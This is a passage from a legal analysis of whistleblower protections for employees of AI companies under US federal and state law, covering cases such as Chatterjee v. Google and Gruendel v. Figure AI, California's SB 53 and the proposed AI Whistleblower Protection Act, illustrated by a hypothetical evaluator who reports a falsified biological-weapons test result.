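The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its agreements with departing staff made them give up their right to whistleblower rewards. The SEC didn't have to show that the clause had stopped anyone from reporting.

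But the rule is narrow. It leaves a company free to stop an employee from talking to a journalist, and it doesn't cover a report to another agency that has nothing to do with securities. The SEC enforces the rule, so a worker who has signed an unlawful agreement depends on the agency to act.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 offers broader immunity, protecting a person from liability under federal and state trade secret law if she reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also use the secret in a retaliation lawsuit if she files the documents under seal, so that the public cannot read them.

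The immunity applies at both private and listed companies and isn't limited to reports of fraud. An evaluator who suspected a crime could therefore give a federal agency the record of a failed test. But the immunity covers only reports of a suspected "violation of law", so it doesn't cover a report that a model is dangerous when no rule forbids the danger. The act protects her from a lawsuit for theft of a trade secret but may not protect her from one for breach of contract.

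Disclosures to the press remain risky. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* discusses Christopher Wylie, who revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles. His account led to several federal inquiries, but he risked liability for breaking non-disclosure agreements. The 2016 act would not give immunity to someone who took trade secrets to a newspaper, even if the story helped investigators.

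### Enforcement against "AI washing"

"AI washing" means making false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI. Federal agencies have acted against such claims under ordinary laws on fraud and deception.

In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid $400,000 between them. Delphia had said it used its clients' data in an AI system that predicted which companies would do well, but it had no such system. In January 2025 the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold AI software for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed the software removed the need for human order-takers, but most orders needed human help.

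Private companies can face the same charges. In April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors accused Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, of raising more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed its users' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed the purchases by hand and that the true automation rate was effectively zero. Dodd-Frank could have protected an employee who noticed this and wrote to the SEC, but not one who only confronted the founder.

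The FTC has brought similar cases on behalf of consumers. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 after advertising a "robot lawyer" that it had never tested against human lawyers. Workado claimed 98 per cent accuracy for a tool that detects AI-written text, but the FTC said tests showed 53 per cent accuracy on general writing. Employees of either company would have had useful evidence to give the FTC, but little federal protection if they did so.

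These cases help whistleblowers indirectly. An employee who reports that her company exaggerated its AI to investors can cite them as evidence that she reasonably believed the company violated securities law. They help less with safety claims, because in each case the company had exaggerated what its product could do. A developer that hides a dangerous ability understates what its model can do, and an employee would have to explain why that also deceives investors.

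### Chatterjee v. Google

Satrajit Chatterjee, a former senior engineering manager at Google, says the company dismissed him in March 2022 for reporting false claims about AI. The dispute is about a method for arranging the components of a computer chip. In April 2020 Google researchers released a paper stating that the method took under six hours and gave results at least as good as those of human designers. The journal *Nature* published a version in June 2021.

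Chatterjee's team was responsible for testing the method for commercial use. According to Chatterjee's *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), the results were mixed. He alleges that the researchers adjusted their own method for each chip design but left competing tools on default settings, and did not clearly disclose this.

He gives three reasons for thinking this was fraud. Google was discussing a cloud computing deal worth about $120 million with another company, which might have signed for fear of missing out on the technology. The claims might also have raised Alphabet's share price. Finally, the claims broke promises of scientific excellence in Google's AI principles and in its code of conduct, which Alphabet publishes on its website for investors.

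The share price argument fits federal whistleblower law best, although Google could reply that one research paper was too minor to matter to investors in a company as large as Alphabet. The argument about the cloud deal concerns fraud against a business partner, so it depends on the disputed question of whether wire fraud must harm shareholders. The argument about Google's principles looks weakest, since courts often treat general promises of excellence as too vague to deceive anyone.

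Chatterjee also alleges that internal emails show two of the researchers knew they were overstating the results. One email quoted in the complaint can be read more charitably. In it, a researcher wrote that the team had no evidence either way on whether the method worked on types of chip other than Google's own, and that it was safest to make no claim.

In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), researchers behind the method deny any fraud and say that Google relies on the method to design its own AI chips. They also quote a Google investigator as saying that the whistleblower suspected fraud but said he had no evidence of it. That could damage Chatterjee's case, because he needs to have had reasonable grounds. He could answer that he had his team's test results and lacked only proof that anyone had meant to deceive.

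Other researchers still disagree about the science. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) reports that outsiders could not reproduce the claims in *Nature*, and cites a 2022 study from inside Google in which an older technique did better. The method's defenders reply that the outside tests did not follow the procedure in their paper. A court doesn't have to settle this dispute, because Chatterjee could have had reasonable grounds for his report even if he was wrong about the chips.

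He sued under California law, which protects reports of violations of any state or federal statute and so avoids some of the limits of Sarbanes-Oxley. Google called the dispute "a disagreement between scientists" and asked the court to dismiss the case. *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (Bloomberg News, 2023) reports that Judge Frederick Chung tentatively refused in July 2023, writing that an internal personnel matter could also involve a report of unlawful conduct. Google had already got some other claims dismissed. The court does not appear to have decided since then whether Google retaliated.

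### Gruendel v. Figure AI

Robert Gruendel led product safety at Figure AI, a private company that builds humanoid robots and wants to put them in homes. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, saying the company had fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives.

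Gruendel alleges that one robot hit with more than twenty times the force that causes pain during tests, enough to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a steel refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee, and that the company removed a safety feature because an engineer disliked how it looked.

Gruendel's most important allegation for securities law, as Kalil reports in *'Skull-Cracking Force'*, is that executives showed investors a robot safety plan during a funding round and quietly cut it back after the round closed. This could be securities fraud if they already intended to abandon the plan when they presented it, but it might not be if they changed their minds later. Gruendel would therefore need evidence of what they intended at the time.

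Sarbanes-Oxley wouldn't protect him because Figure is private, and published accounts of his suit don't suggest that he went to the SEC before his dismissal. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a summary by a French law firm, lists three legal grounds for the suit, all under California law. The case is in federal court but doesn't rest on a federal whistleblower statute.

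Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims are false. According to his complaint, he had received a raise and a good review weeks earlier, and the company told him at the time that it was dismissing him because of a "change in business direction". If the company did tell him that, its explanation has changed, and a jury may treat the change as a sign that it is hiding the real reason. Figure may point to a June 2025 post in which Gruendel praised its attention to safety, though the post was about the robot's battery.

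No court had tested his claims at trial by December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). The funding round that Figure announced in September 2025 valued it at $39 billion, but its staff have less federal protection than the staff of a small listed company.

### When the government pays

Employees can seek protection under other federal laws when a false claim about AI involves public money. One is the False Claims Act, which punishes people who cheat the federal government out of money and protects workers who try to stop them. In July 2026, a former research director at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, filed a lawsuit in Minnesota that includes a claim of retaliation under the Act.

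She alleges that colleagues skipped or rushed the ethical review of AI research and that one team deleted bad results to hide a 67 per cent error rate. Ten other whistleblower reports allegedly raised similar concerns about that project. She says managers began to exclude her within days of her report to the legal department in February 2025 (Romero, 2026, *AI expert alleges Mayo Clinic fired her over compliance complaints*). The hospital later eliminated her job while she was on medical leave, in a layoff that she says affected nobody else. She has also brought claims over disability and medical leave. No court had ruled on any of this when Romero wrote in July.

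The False Claims Act is about government money, so she will have to connect her reports of deleted bad results to false claims for federal funds, such as research grants. Many courts also require the worker to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not reported. That is harder than proving that the report was a "contributing factor," as in a Sarbanes-Oxley case. She says she received a $7,000 raise in March 2025, after her report. The raise could help her by suggesting that her work was good, or help the hospital by suggesting that it was not yet punishing her.

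A separate, broader law covers government employees. In October 2020 the Department of Veterans Affairs hired a technology specialist to help it decide disability claims faster. The department said its AI tool saved three to five days per claim. The specialist analysed 716,000 claims and found that the tool delayed them by five days on average. He told his supervisor, published a blog post with the department's approval, and then went to the chief technology officer. In July 2021 the department withdrew the tool and removed him within days of each other, though it had rated his work "Fully Successful".

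The board that hears federal workers' complaints dismissed the case of a Veterans Affairs whistleblower who had exposed a flawed AI tool, without considering whether the department had retaliated against him. A federal appeals court reversed that decision on 22 September 2026 (Santiago, *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, 2026). The judges held that he had given enough detail to allege "gross mismanagement", one of the subjects on which federal employees may report. They did not decide whether the department had retaliated.

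The court asked whether returning the unchanged tool to use on real claims was plausibly an error so serious that reasonable people could not debate it. He did not have to claim that anyone had broken the law or deceived an investor. The test excludes ordinary disagreements about technology, and Google describes its dispute with Chatterjee as one of those. An engineer who found the same fault in a private company's product could not use this law.

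Some private-sector workers have similar protection. Since 2013, two federal laws have covered employees of government contractors, one for defence contracts and the other for most civilian ones. They protect reports of gross mismanagement of a contract, waste of public money, breaches of law related to a contract, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Employees can report to Congress, certain federal officials, or a manager responsible for dealing with misconduct. Separate rules cover work for intelligence agencies.

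These laws may be the most useful federal protection for safety staff, because they protect reports of danger even when no fraud is involved. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But it is unclear how closely the danger must relate to the contract. A company could argue that a problem with its consumer chatbot is unrelated to its government work.

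Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests relaxing the danger test if the government ever took over development of the most advanced AI. A worker would only need to reasonably believe that her disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would help someone who reports a small chance of an enormous harm, which may not count as a "specific" danger. But it might also cover almost anyone who thinks the whole project is reckless.

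### The evaluator's case

An evaluator dismissed by a private AI company for telling her manager that a safety report was false would probably lose a retaliation claim under federal securities law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act doesn't cover her because her employer is private. Dodd-Frank might have protected her if the company had used the report to attract investors and she had told the SEC before she was dismissed. Writing to the SEC now would not make her dismissal unlawful, but the company could not use her non-disclosure agreement to stop her, and she might qualify for a reward.

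The employee would have a better claim if her company held a federal contract. A model that helps people build a biological weapon is a strong example of a substantial and specific danger. She would not need to show that anyone broke the law, but she would need to show that her manager was responsible for dealing with misconduct. If the company had sold the same model to a federal agency, it could hardly argue that the danger was unrelated to its government work.

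Her position would also improve if the company had listed its shares before she reported. Sarbanes-Oxley would then protect what she told her manager, as long as she reasonably believed the false report deceived investors. After Nielsen, the company would argue she had raised a safety problem, not fraud. She could reply that it had publicly denied a danger that might cost it customers and bring lawsuits. Her reply would be stronger if she had mentioned investors when she reported to her manager.

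If she worked for a private testing contractor, her protection could depend on whether the developer had listed shares. If it had, she could rely on Lawson. Some lower courts have refused to extend that ruling to contractors' staff who report that a listed company was defrauded, but she would be reporting a false statement by the listed company itself. If the developer was private, her protection would depend on there being a federal contract, and the contractor laws also cover subcontractors' staff. In either case, her claim would be against the testing firm that dismissed her. A developer that ended the firm's contract because of her report would probably not be liable to her under any of these laws.

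## What do California and other US states protect?

California has two laws that could protect an AI employee who reports a danger or a false safety claim. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects safety staff at frontier developers, even when the danger they report breaks no law. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, an older law, protects employees of any company, but only when they report a breach of the law. SB 53 also widened the older law's reach by making some false statements about AI illegal.

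### Which companies and workers SB 53 covers

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to publish evidence that the state can check. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach as a way to learn about AI's risks before writing stricter rules.

The act applies to frontier developers, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines as those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue of more than $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. A start-up that has trained only a small biology model falls outside the act, however dangerous that model is.

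The act's whistleblower rules protect only a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that injures someone, and some model thefts. An evaluator who runs weapons tests clearly qualifies, but a salesperson who finds a falsified test result in a shared folder does not. An engineer who trains models and occasionally works on safeguards may or may not qualify, because the act doesn't say how much of her job must concern safety.

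### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A covered employee may report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

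The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

This excludes many harms. If a chatbot encouraged hundreds of users to harm themselves, each case would be a separate incident, and none would reach the threshold. Racial bias and mass unemployment aren't on the list. The act also excludes risks from lawful federal activity and from information already publicly available in much the same form. An employer could use the second exclusion to argue that a model's weapons advice was already available in a textbook.

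Under California's act, a risk must be foreseeable and material, but it doesn't have to be more likely than not. A 2 per cent chance of an epidemic might therefore qualify, while a British employer could argue that it was not "likely".

The act seems to protect employees who report a risk before anyone has been hurt, although an investigation by San Francisco Public Press reported that it mostly protects them only afterward. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do generally require harm, but the act uses that term to define who is a covered employee. What a covered employee may report depends on catastrophic risk, which is a risk of future harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the newspaper that it protects reports made before or after harm occurs.

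### When reporting a false statement is protected

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks their models pose or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frontier AI framework, the safety policy that the act requires them to publish. A covered employee may report a breach of any of these rules without having to show that the false or misleading statement created a danger.

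Suppose a developer announces that its model passed a biological weapons test when it actually failed. An employee who reports this is protected because the false statement is about catastrophic risk. She would also be protected if she reported that the company falsely claimed to have hired outside testers for that risk, since the claim misrepresents how the company manages it. This protection would not cover reports of false claims that the model writes better code than its rivals or that a chatbot is suitable for children, because those claims are not about catastrophic risk.

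The ban covers private statements as well as public ones, so a lie told privately to a regulator or an outside tester could violate it. Paragraph 64 of the AI Convention's explanatory report mentions only public statements.

The rule does not cover statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception could be the hardest part for an employee to judge, because she may know that a published result is wrong without knowing what the people who wrote it believed. She needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rule, so she doesn't have to disprove every innocent explanation. But her case is stronger if she can show that the people who wrote the report had received the failed result. If she warns them and they repeat the claim, the company will find it much harder to argue that it acted in good faith.

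California also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so one that ignores its own safety policy will often be breaking the law, and its staff can report it. Bommasani and colleagues had used this as their example of dangerous but lawful conduct. However, the company writes the framework and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

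Only the attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and only large developers are subject to them. A smaller frontier developer that lied about a catastrophic risk would violate the act but face no fine under it. An employee who reported the lie would still have protection.

### Channels, proof and remedies

A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She can use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. These recipients do not include journalists or groups such as METR.

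California's whistleblower protections for AI employees surprisingly do not name the Office of Emergency Services as a recipient of reports, although developers must report critical safety incidents to it and members of the public may. Section 1102.5 probably protects an employee who reports a breach of the law to the office, because it covers reports to government agencies. She may have no protection if she reports a danger that breaks no law, so the attorney general is the safer choice.

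Large developers must provide an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation, and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. All frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by sending one each year that staff must acknowledge. They may not use contracts to prevent protected reports.

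The burden of proof resembles the one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Once the employee shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same if she had not made the report.

A whistleblower can ask a court for a temporary order while her case continues, and needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the whistleblower rules. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would make her colleagues afraid to speak up. The order stays in force during an appeal, but it doesn't prevent the company from dismissing her for unrelated conduct.

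An employee who wins her case can recover her lawyers' fees. The whistleblower sections don't mention damages, lost pay or equity, but they preserve remedies under other laws. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the secure channel and the notices to staff but thought the act fell short.

### Whom the late amendments left out

Earlier versions of SB 53 protected all employees, as well as contractors, board members and corporate officers. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 restricted protection to safety staff, according to San Francisco Public Press. The California Legislature's summary of changes includes the "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on the bill,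 because the amendments had appeared only the week before.

The Signals Network, which supports tech-industry whistleblowers, backed an early draft but called the narrower scope "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy complained that the final text covered only certain people in certain parts of a company. When asked about the 2025 changes, Wiener said he couldn't remember the details. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have protected contractors and advisers, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

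Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, arguing that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly, and that developers had a real interest in protecting trade secrets. His argument is stronger against protecting leaks to the press than against protecting reports to the attorney general, who must consider trade secrets before passing a report on. It also gives no reason to trust an engineer outside the safety team less than one inside it.

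Many of the excluded workers already had some protection, which is the stronger reply to the critics. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) points out that section 1102.5 protects public and private employees who report a breach of any federal, state or local law, either internally or to a government agency. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees who don't count as "covered employees" under the act. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that any employee who reports a breach of the act's duties is protected, because those duties are binding.

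So the salesperson who found the falsified test could still report it under section 1102.5, because the developer's false statement would violate SB 53.

| | SB 53's whistleblower rules | Section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Safety staff at frontier developers | Employees of any company |
| Lawful but dangerous conduct? | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic | No |
| Breaches of law? | Breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of any law or regulation, including SB 53 |
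| False statements? | About catastrophic risk, or a large developer's safety framework | Any that break a law, such as consumer law |
| Who may receive the report? | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Any government agency, managers, some colleagues |
| Reports to the press? | No | No |
| Anonymous internal channel? | Large developers must provide one | Not required |

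Section 1102.5 has two other advantages. First, it protects a report even if making it was part of the employee's job. SB 53 has no such provision, but it protects only safety staff, so it would make little sense to exclude the warnings they give as part of their work. Second, if an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected report, the punishment is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer rebuts that presumption. This rule comes from SB 497, a California law that Ganz and Koch recommend other legislators copy.

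The critics are still right about two groups. Employees outside safety roles have no protection under either law if they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule. Genuine freelancers have no protection even if they report a crime, because both laws cover only employees. However, California counts many workers as employees even when companies call them contractors, so a worker's protection depends more on her actual working conditions than on the label in her contract.

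### What has happened under these laws

No retaliation lawsuit under SB 53's whistleblower rules appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence of how many employees have used the rules, because reports to the attorney general are exempt from the state's public records law, and his office doesn't have to publish anonymised information about them until 2027.

Devin Kim's case against xAI relies on the older law. The company dismissed him on 15 September 2025, two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53. In *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight filed in June, Kim says he warned managers that Grok discriminated against some racial groups and could help people make bombs or biological weapons.

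To use section 1102.5, Kim has to connect these warnings to laws that he reasonably believed xAI was breaking. For weapons, he cites a federal statute on spreading information about explosives. By his account, a violation would require that the company knew or had reason to know that particular users intended violence, which may be hard to show for a chatbot with millions of users. He also cites a state provision on AI and discrimination, but the passage he quotes describes what "should" happen and reads more like a policy than a rule for companies.

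Kim also says he believed xAI was breaking California's consumer and competition laws by misleadingly presenting Grok to consumers as safe, unbiased and accurate. An employee who reported such a claim could be protected by section 1102.5, even though the FTC Act would not protect her. But the complaint doesn't describe Kim telling a manager that the company's marketing was false, which weakens his argument. He could reply that his findings on bias showed the marketing was false.

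The timing helps Kim, who says he briefed Elon Musk on his safety work on 12 September, three days before his dismissal and well within the 90 days. He also says that xAI's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, told him that Kim's supervisor kept changing the reason for firing him. These are one side's allegations, as is Kim's claim that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his equity from vesting.

If he had lost his job a few months later, SB 53 would have made part of his case easier. He would probably have been a covered employee, because he had joined xAI's safety team full-time in July 2025. He could have relied on the danger of biological weapons without finding another law that xAI had broken, but he would still have needed to find one for his warnings about racial bias.

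The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 may also have been covered employees. But if OpenAI punished them for what they told METR, as Korbak's account suggests, neither of the California laws clearly protects them. They would have to show that OpenAI's real reason for punishing them was something they had reported to a manager or an authority.

### New York, Connecticut and Illinois

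New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier developers, in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The final act doesn't protect whistleblowers, as the law firm Davis Polk confirms. The original act had a section that covered employees, contractors and subcontractors, but the amended act dropped it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* dates the removal to an earlier amendment.

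AI employees in New York may be better off than many in California. New York's general whistleblower law protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if no one broke a rule. It sets no minimum number of deaths and covers employees in any role, as well as many independent contractors. An engineer outside the safety team who thought a lawful model could help someone make a weapon would have a claim in New York but probably not in California.

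Connecticut copied more of California's approach. Its SB 5, a broad AI law signed in 2026, has protected some staff at frontier developers since 1 October. It uses California's computing and revenue thresholds and requires large developers to set up internal reporting channels, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026).

According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Connecticut protects anyone who already counts as a whistleblower under state law. It also protects employees responsible for catastrophic risks who have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. As in California, a worker's job therefore determines whether she is protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

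Illinois will go further than either in one respect by making developers hire independent auditors. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and includes confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Developers must notify every employee, not just safety staff, of these rights.

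Individuals cannot sue under the Illinois act, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*. But the act also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act, which does let employees sue, to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports of violations. Since 2025 the general law has also covered reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, so Illinois employees, like those in New York, may not need to show that a risk is catastrophic.

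Federal proposals to override state AI rules put all of these AI laws at risk. General whistleblower laws are probably safer because they don't single out AI, but an employee could no longer cite a breach of SB 53 if that act were overridden.

### The evaluator's case

If the evaluator worked in California for a frontier developer, both of the state's laws would probably protect her. She is a covered employee because her job is to assess catastrophic risks, and she may make her report to her manager. She had reasonable cause to believe that the company had made a false statement about a biological weapons risk. SB 53 forbids lying about the test result even though no law required the test.

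She could also argue that releasing the model was a specific and substantial danger. The company might reply that the model's help was not "expert-level", or that the same instructions were online. Those replies are less useful against her report of the false statement, because the company told the public that the model had passed. Its best defence against that report would be that it had retested the model and honestly believed the published result.

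The company might also argue that she disclosed nothing because her manager already knew about the failed test. California's Supreme Court rejected that argument under section 1102.5 in People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's (2023), where a bar worker had complained to the owner about unpaid wages. If the company dismissed her within 90 days of her report, the presumption of retaliation would apply. She should bring claims under both laws and ask for a temporary order to get her job back.

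Her position would be much weaker if the company had never trained a model above the computing threshold. SB 53 wouldn't apply, so she would need to find another law that the false report broke. That might be consumer law if the company used the report to sell the model. If it gave the model away, she might be able to point only to the danger, which section 1102.5 doesn't cover.

She could now take her evidence to the attorney general, which would be much less risky than going to a newspaper. SB 53 doesn't specify whether it protects someone who makes her first outside report after losing her job, but the company would struggle to enforce a contract that forbade the report.

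If she worked for a testing contractor, SB 53's whistleblower rules probably wouldn't protect her. They bind frontier developers, and the firm that dismissed her isn't one. She could argue that the definition of a covered employee doesn't say who must employ her, so the rules also bar the developer from retaliating against her. But the legislature's decision to remove contractors would count heavily against that reading.

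Section 1102.5 would still protect the evaluator from retaliation by the testing firm, because she is its employee. California courts have applied the law to reports of wrongdoing by people other than the employer, and the developer's false statement broke SB 53. A freelancer who ran the same test would probably have no claim. If the developer cancelled the firm's contract because of the evaluator's report, she would have no obvious claim against the developer unless it controlled her work closely enough to count as her employer too.

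## What would the AI Whistleblower Protection Act change?

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect workers at almost any American company who report a serious danger from AI, even if nobody has broken a law. Chuck Grassley, the Republican senator who had questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements, introduced it as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu lead the companion bill in the House of Representatives, H.R. 3460, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. Neither bill has become law.

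### What an employee could report

The bill protects reports on two subjects. In the U.S. Senate text, the first is an "AI security vulnerability", meaning "any failure or lapse in security that could potentially allow" someone to acquire emerging AI technology by theft or other means. The technology must be about as capable as the best systems of its time. An engineer who noticed that outsiders could copy a frontier model could report it before any theft, without having to identify a law that required better security.

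This definition covers people getting hold of a model but not the model's own behaviour, which was the main danger in the Hugging Face breach. An employee who had warned about that behaviour would probably have to rely on the bill's other category, an "AI violation".

An AI violation can be any breach of federal law "related to or committed during the development, deployment, or use" of AI, even if that law is not about AI. For example, an employee of a recruitment firm could report that the firm's software illegally rejected older applicants.

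An AI violation can also be "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This clause would protect warnings about lawful conduct. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so it covers much more than California's SB 53. However, a general fear that AI will end badly would not be specific enough.

The bill's wording on how an employer responds to a danger is a problem. Federal employees have long had protection when they report a substantial and specific danger, whatever their agency did about it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues call the extra condition unprecedented in federal whistleblower law (*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, July 2026, written for AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank). They argue that a worker would have to show both a danger and an inadequate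 response, and that an employer could use any response, however cosmetic, as a defence.

They somewhat overstate the burden, because the bill also protects a worker who reasonably but wrongly believes that the response was inadequate. The condition most harms people who report early. If an evaluator tells her manager on Monday that a model has failed a weapons test, and the company dismisses her on Tuesday, the company could argue that it had not yet failed to respond to anything when she reported the failure.

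### Who could report, and to whom

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of any person or company that engages in commerce and pays them for work. It sets no threshold for computing power or revenue, and the company need not be publicly traded. The bill would therefore cover a start-up with a small but dangerous biology model, which SB 53 does not. It probably would not protect volunteers or job applicants.

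The bill would protect workers who report to the US Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. It would also protect those who report inside the company to their supervisor or to a colleague they reasonably believe has authority to deal with the problem. People who testify in or assist investigations by these authorities would be protected too.

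The bill does not protect reports to the press or to an outside safety group such as METR. It might not have protected Daniel Kokotajlo's equity in 2024, because OpenAI put it at risk over his refusal to sign an exit agreement, not over a report to a recipient the bill covers.

The protected act must also be "lawful". An employee could lose protection by hacking into a colleague's account for evidence or giving classified test results to someone not cleared to see them.

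### A claim from start to finish

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. The bill sets no deadline of its own for this step, but it borrows the procedure of an aviation whistleblower law, which gives workers 90 days, half the time the Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows. An engineer who spent four months negotiating a severance deal before complaining could lose her claim.

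She could sue in federal court and ask for a jury if the department had not made a final decision within 180 days and the delay was not due to her bad faith. The bill bars lawsuits filed more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after she learned the important facts. Gitau and colleagues interpret this to mean that the later deadline applies. The text does not say so, but it also sets an absolute limit of ten years, which would be pointless if the earlier deadline applied. Someone who had never complained to the department could not sue, even within these limits.

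The burden of proof also comes from the aviation law and is the same as in *Murray v. UBS*. The worker has to show only that her report contributed to the punishment. The bill applies this burden to complaints at the Labor Department but, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, does not repeat it for lawsuits. Because the bill forbids retaliation "because of" a report, a company could argue that the worker must meet a harder test in court. Judges would probably use the same burden at both stages, since the claim is the same, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to the bill.

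A worker who won her case would get her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The value of the double pay depends on whether lost pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures showing median pay for engineers at Anthropic of about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If a court excluded equity, an engineer on that salary would receive roughly $480,000 to $620,000 for a lost year, about what she would have earned had she kept her job. If the court included it, she would receive more than $1.1 million.

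They think the bill probably allows workers to recover equity but warn that the case law is thin. In *Shah v. Skillz*, for instance, a California court held that stock options are not wages.

No contract, company policy or condition of employment could take these rights away. The bill would also bar clauses that force a worker into arbitration or mediation before she can bring her claim, so a company could not use them to keep the dispute private. However, the bill does not require that a whistleblower's identity be kept confidential, make companies set up a reporting channel, or offer a reward.

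### Would it cover a false statement that breaks no federal law?

The bill does not mention false statements, so a report of one would have to count as a report of something else.

The Act would protect a worker who reports a false public statement if the statement broke a federal law. She could report a misleading safety claim about a chatbot as a breach of the FTC Act, which does not itself protect her. An engineer at a private developer who discovered a lie to investors would be protected if she told her manager, whereas the Dodd-Frank Act protects her only if she has first written to the SEC.

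If a company's public statement broke no federal law but hid a serious danger, an employee could still report the danger, because a company that knows its model is dangerous and tells the public it is safe has not responded appropriately.

The bill would not cover reports of some false statements. A private developer might exaggerate its model's coding ability in a research post that no customer or investor relied on. More seriously, a developer might claim that outside experts had tested a model for weapons risks when nobody had. If nothing suggested that the model was dangerous, an employee would have no substantial and specific danger to report, and would have to show that the claim deceived customers or investors. SB 53 forbids that lie, but a breach of state law is not an AI violation under the federal bill.

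The bill is narrower on false public statements than paragraph 64 of the AI Convention's explanatory report, which does not require that the statement hide a danger.

### The evaluator's case

Unlike federal securities law, the bill would not exclude the evaluator because her employer is private or because she told only her manager. She reported that a model gives help with biological weapons after the company had published a report denying the problem. She would have good grounds to believe that the company had failed to respond appropriately.

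The company's best answer would be that it had retrained the model and the new version passed. That might be an appropriate response, but she would still be protected if she reasonably believed that nobody had fixed the problem. The bill does not address the argument that she was only doing her job, though it does not exclude reports made as part of someone's work.

A fired employee would need to complain to the Labor Department within 90 days of her dismissal. She could also take her evidence to an agency or a member of Congress, and the bill would forbid the company to blacklist her for doing so. Taking it to a newspaper would still be risky.

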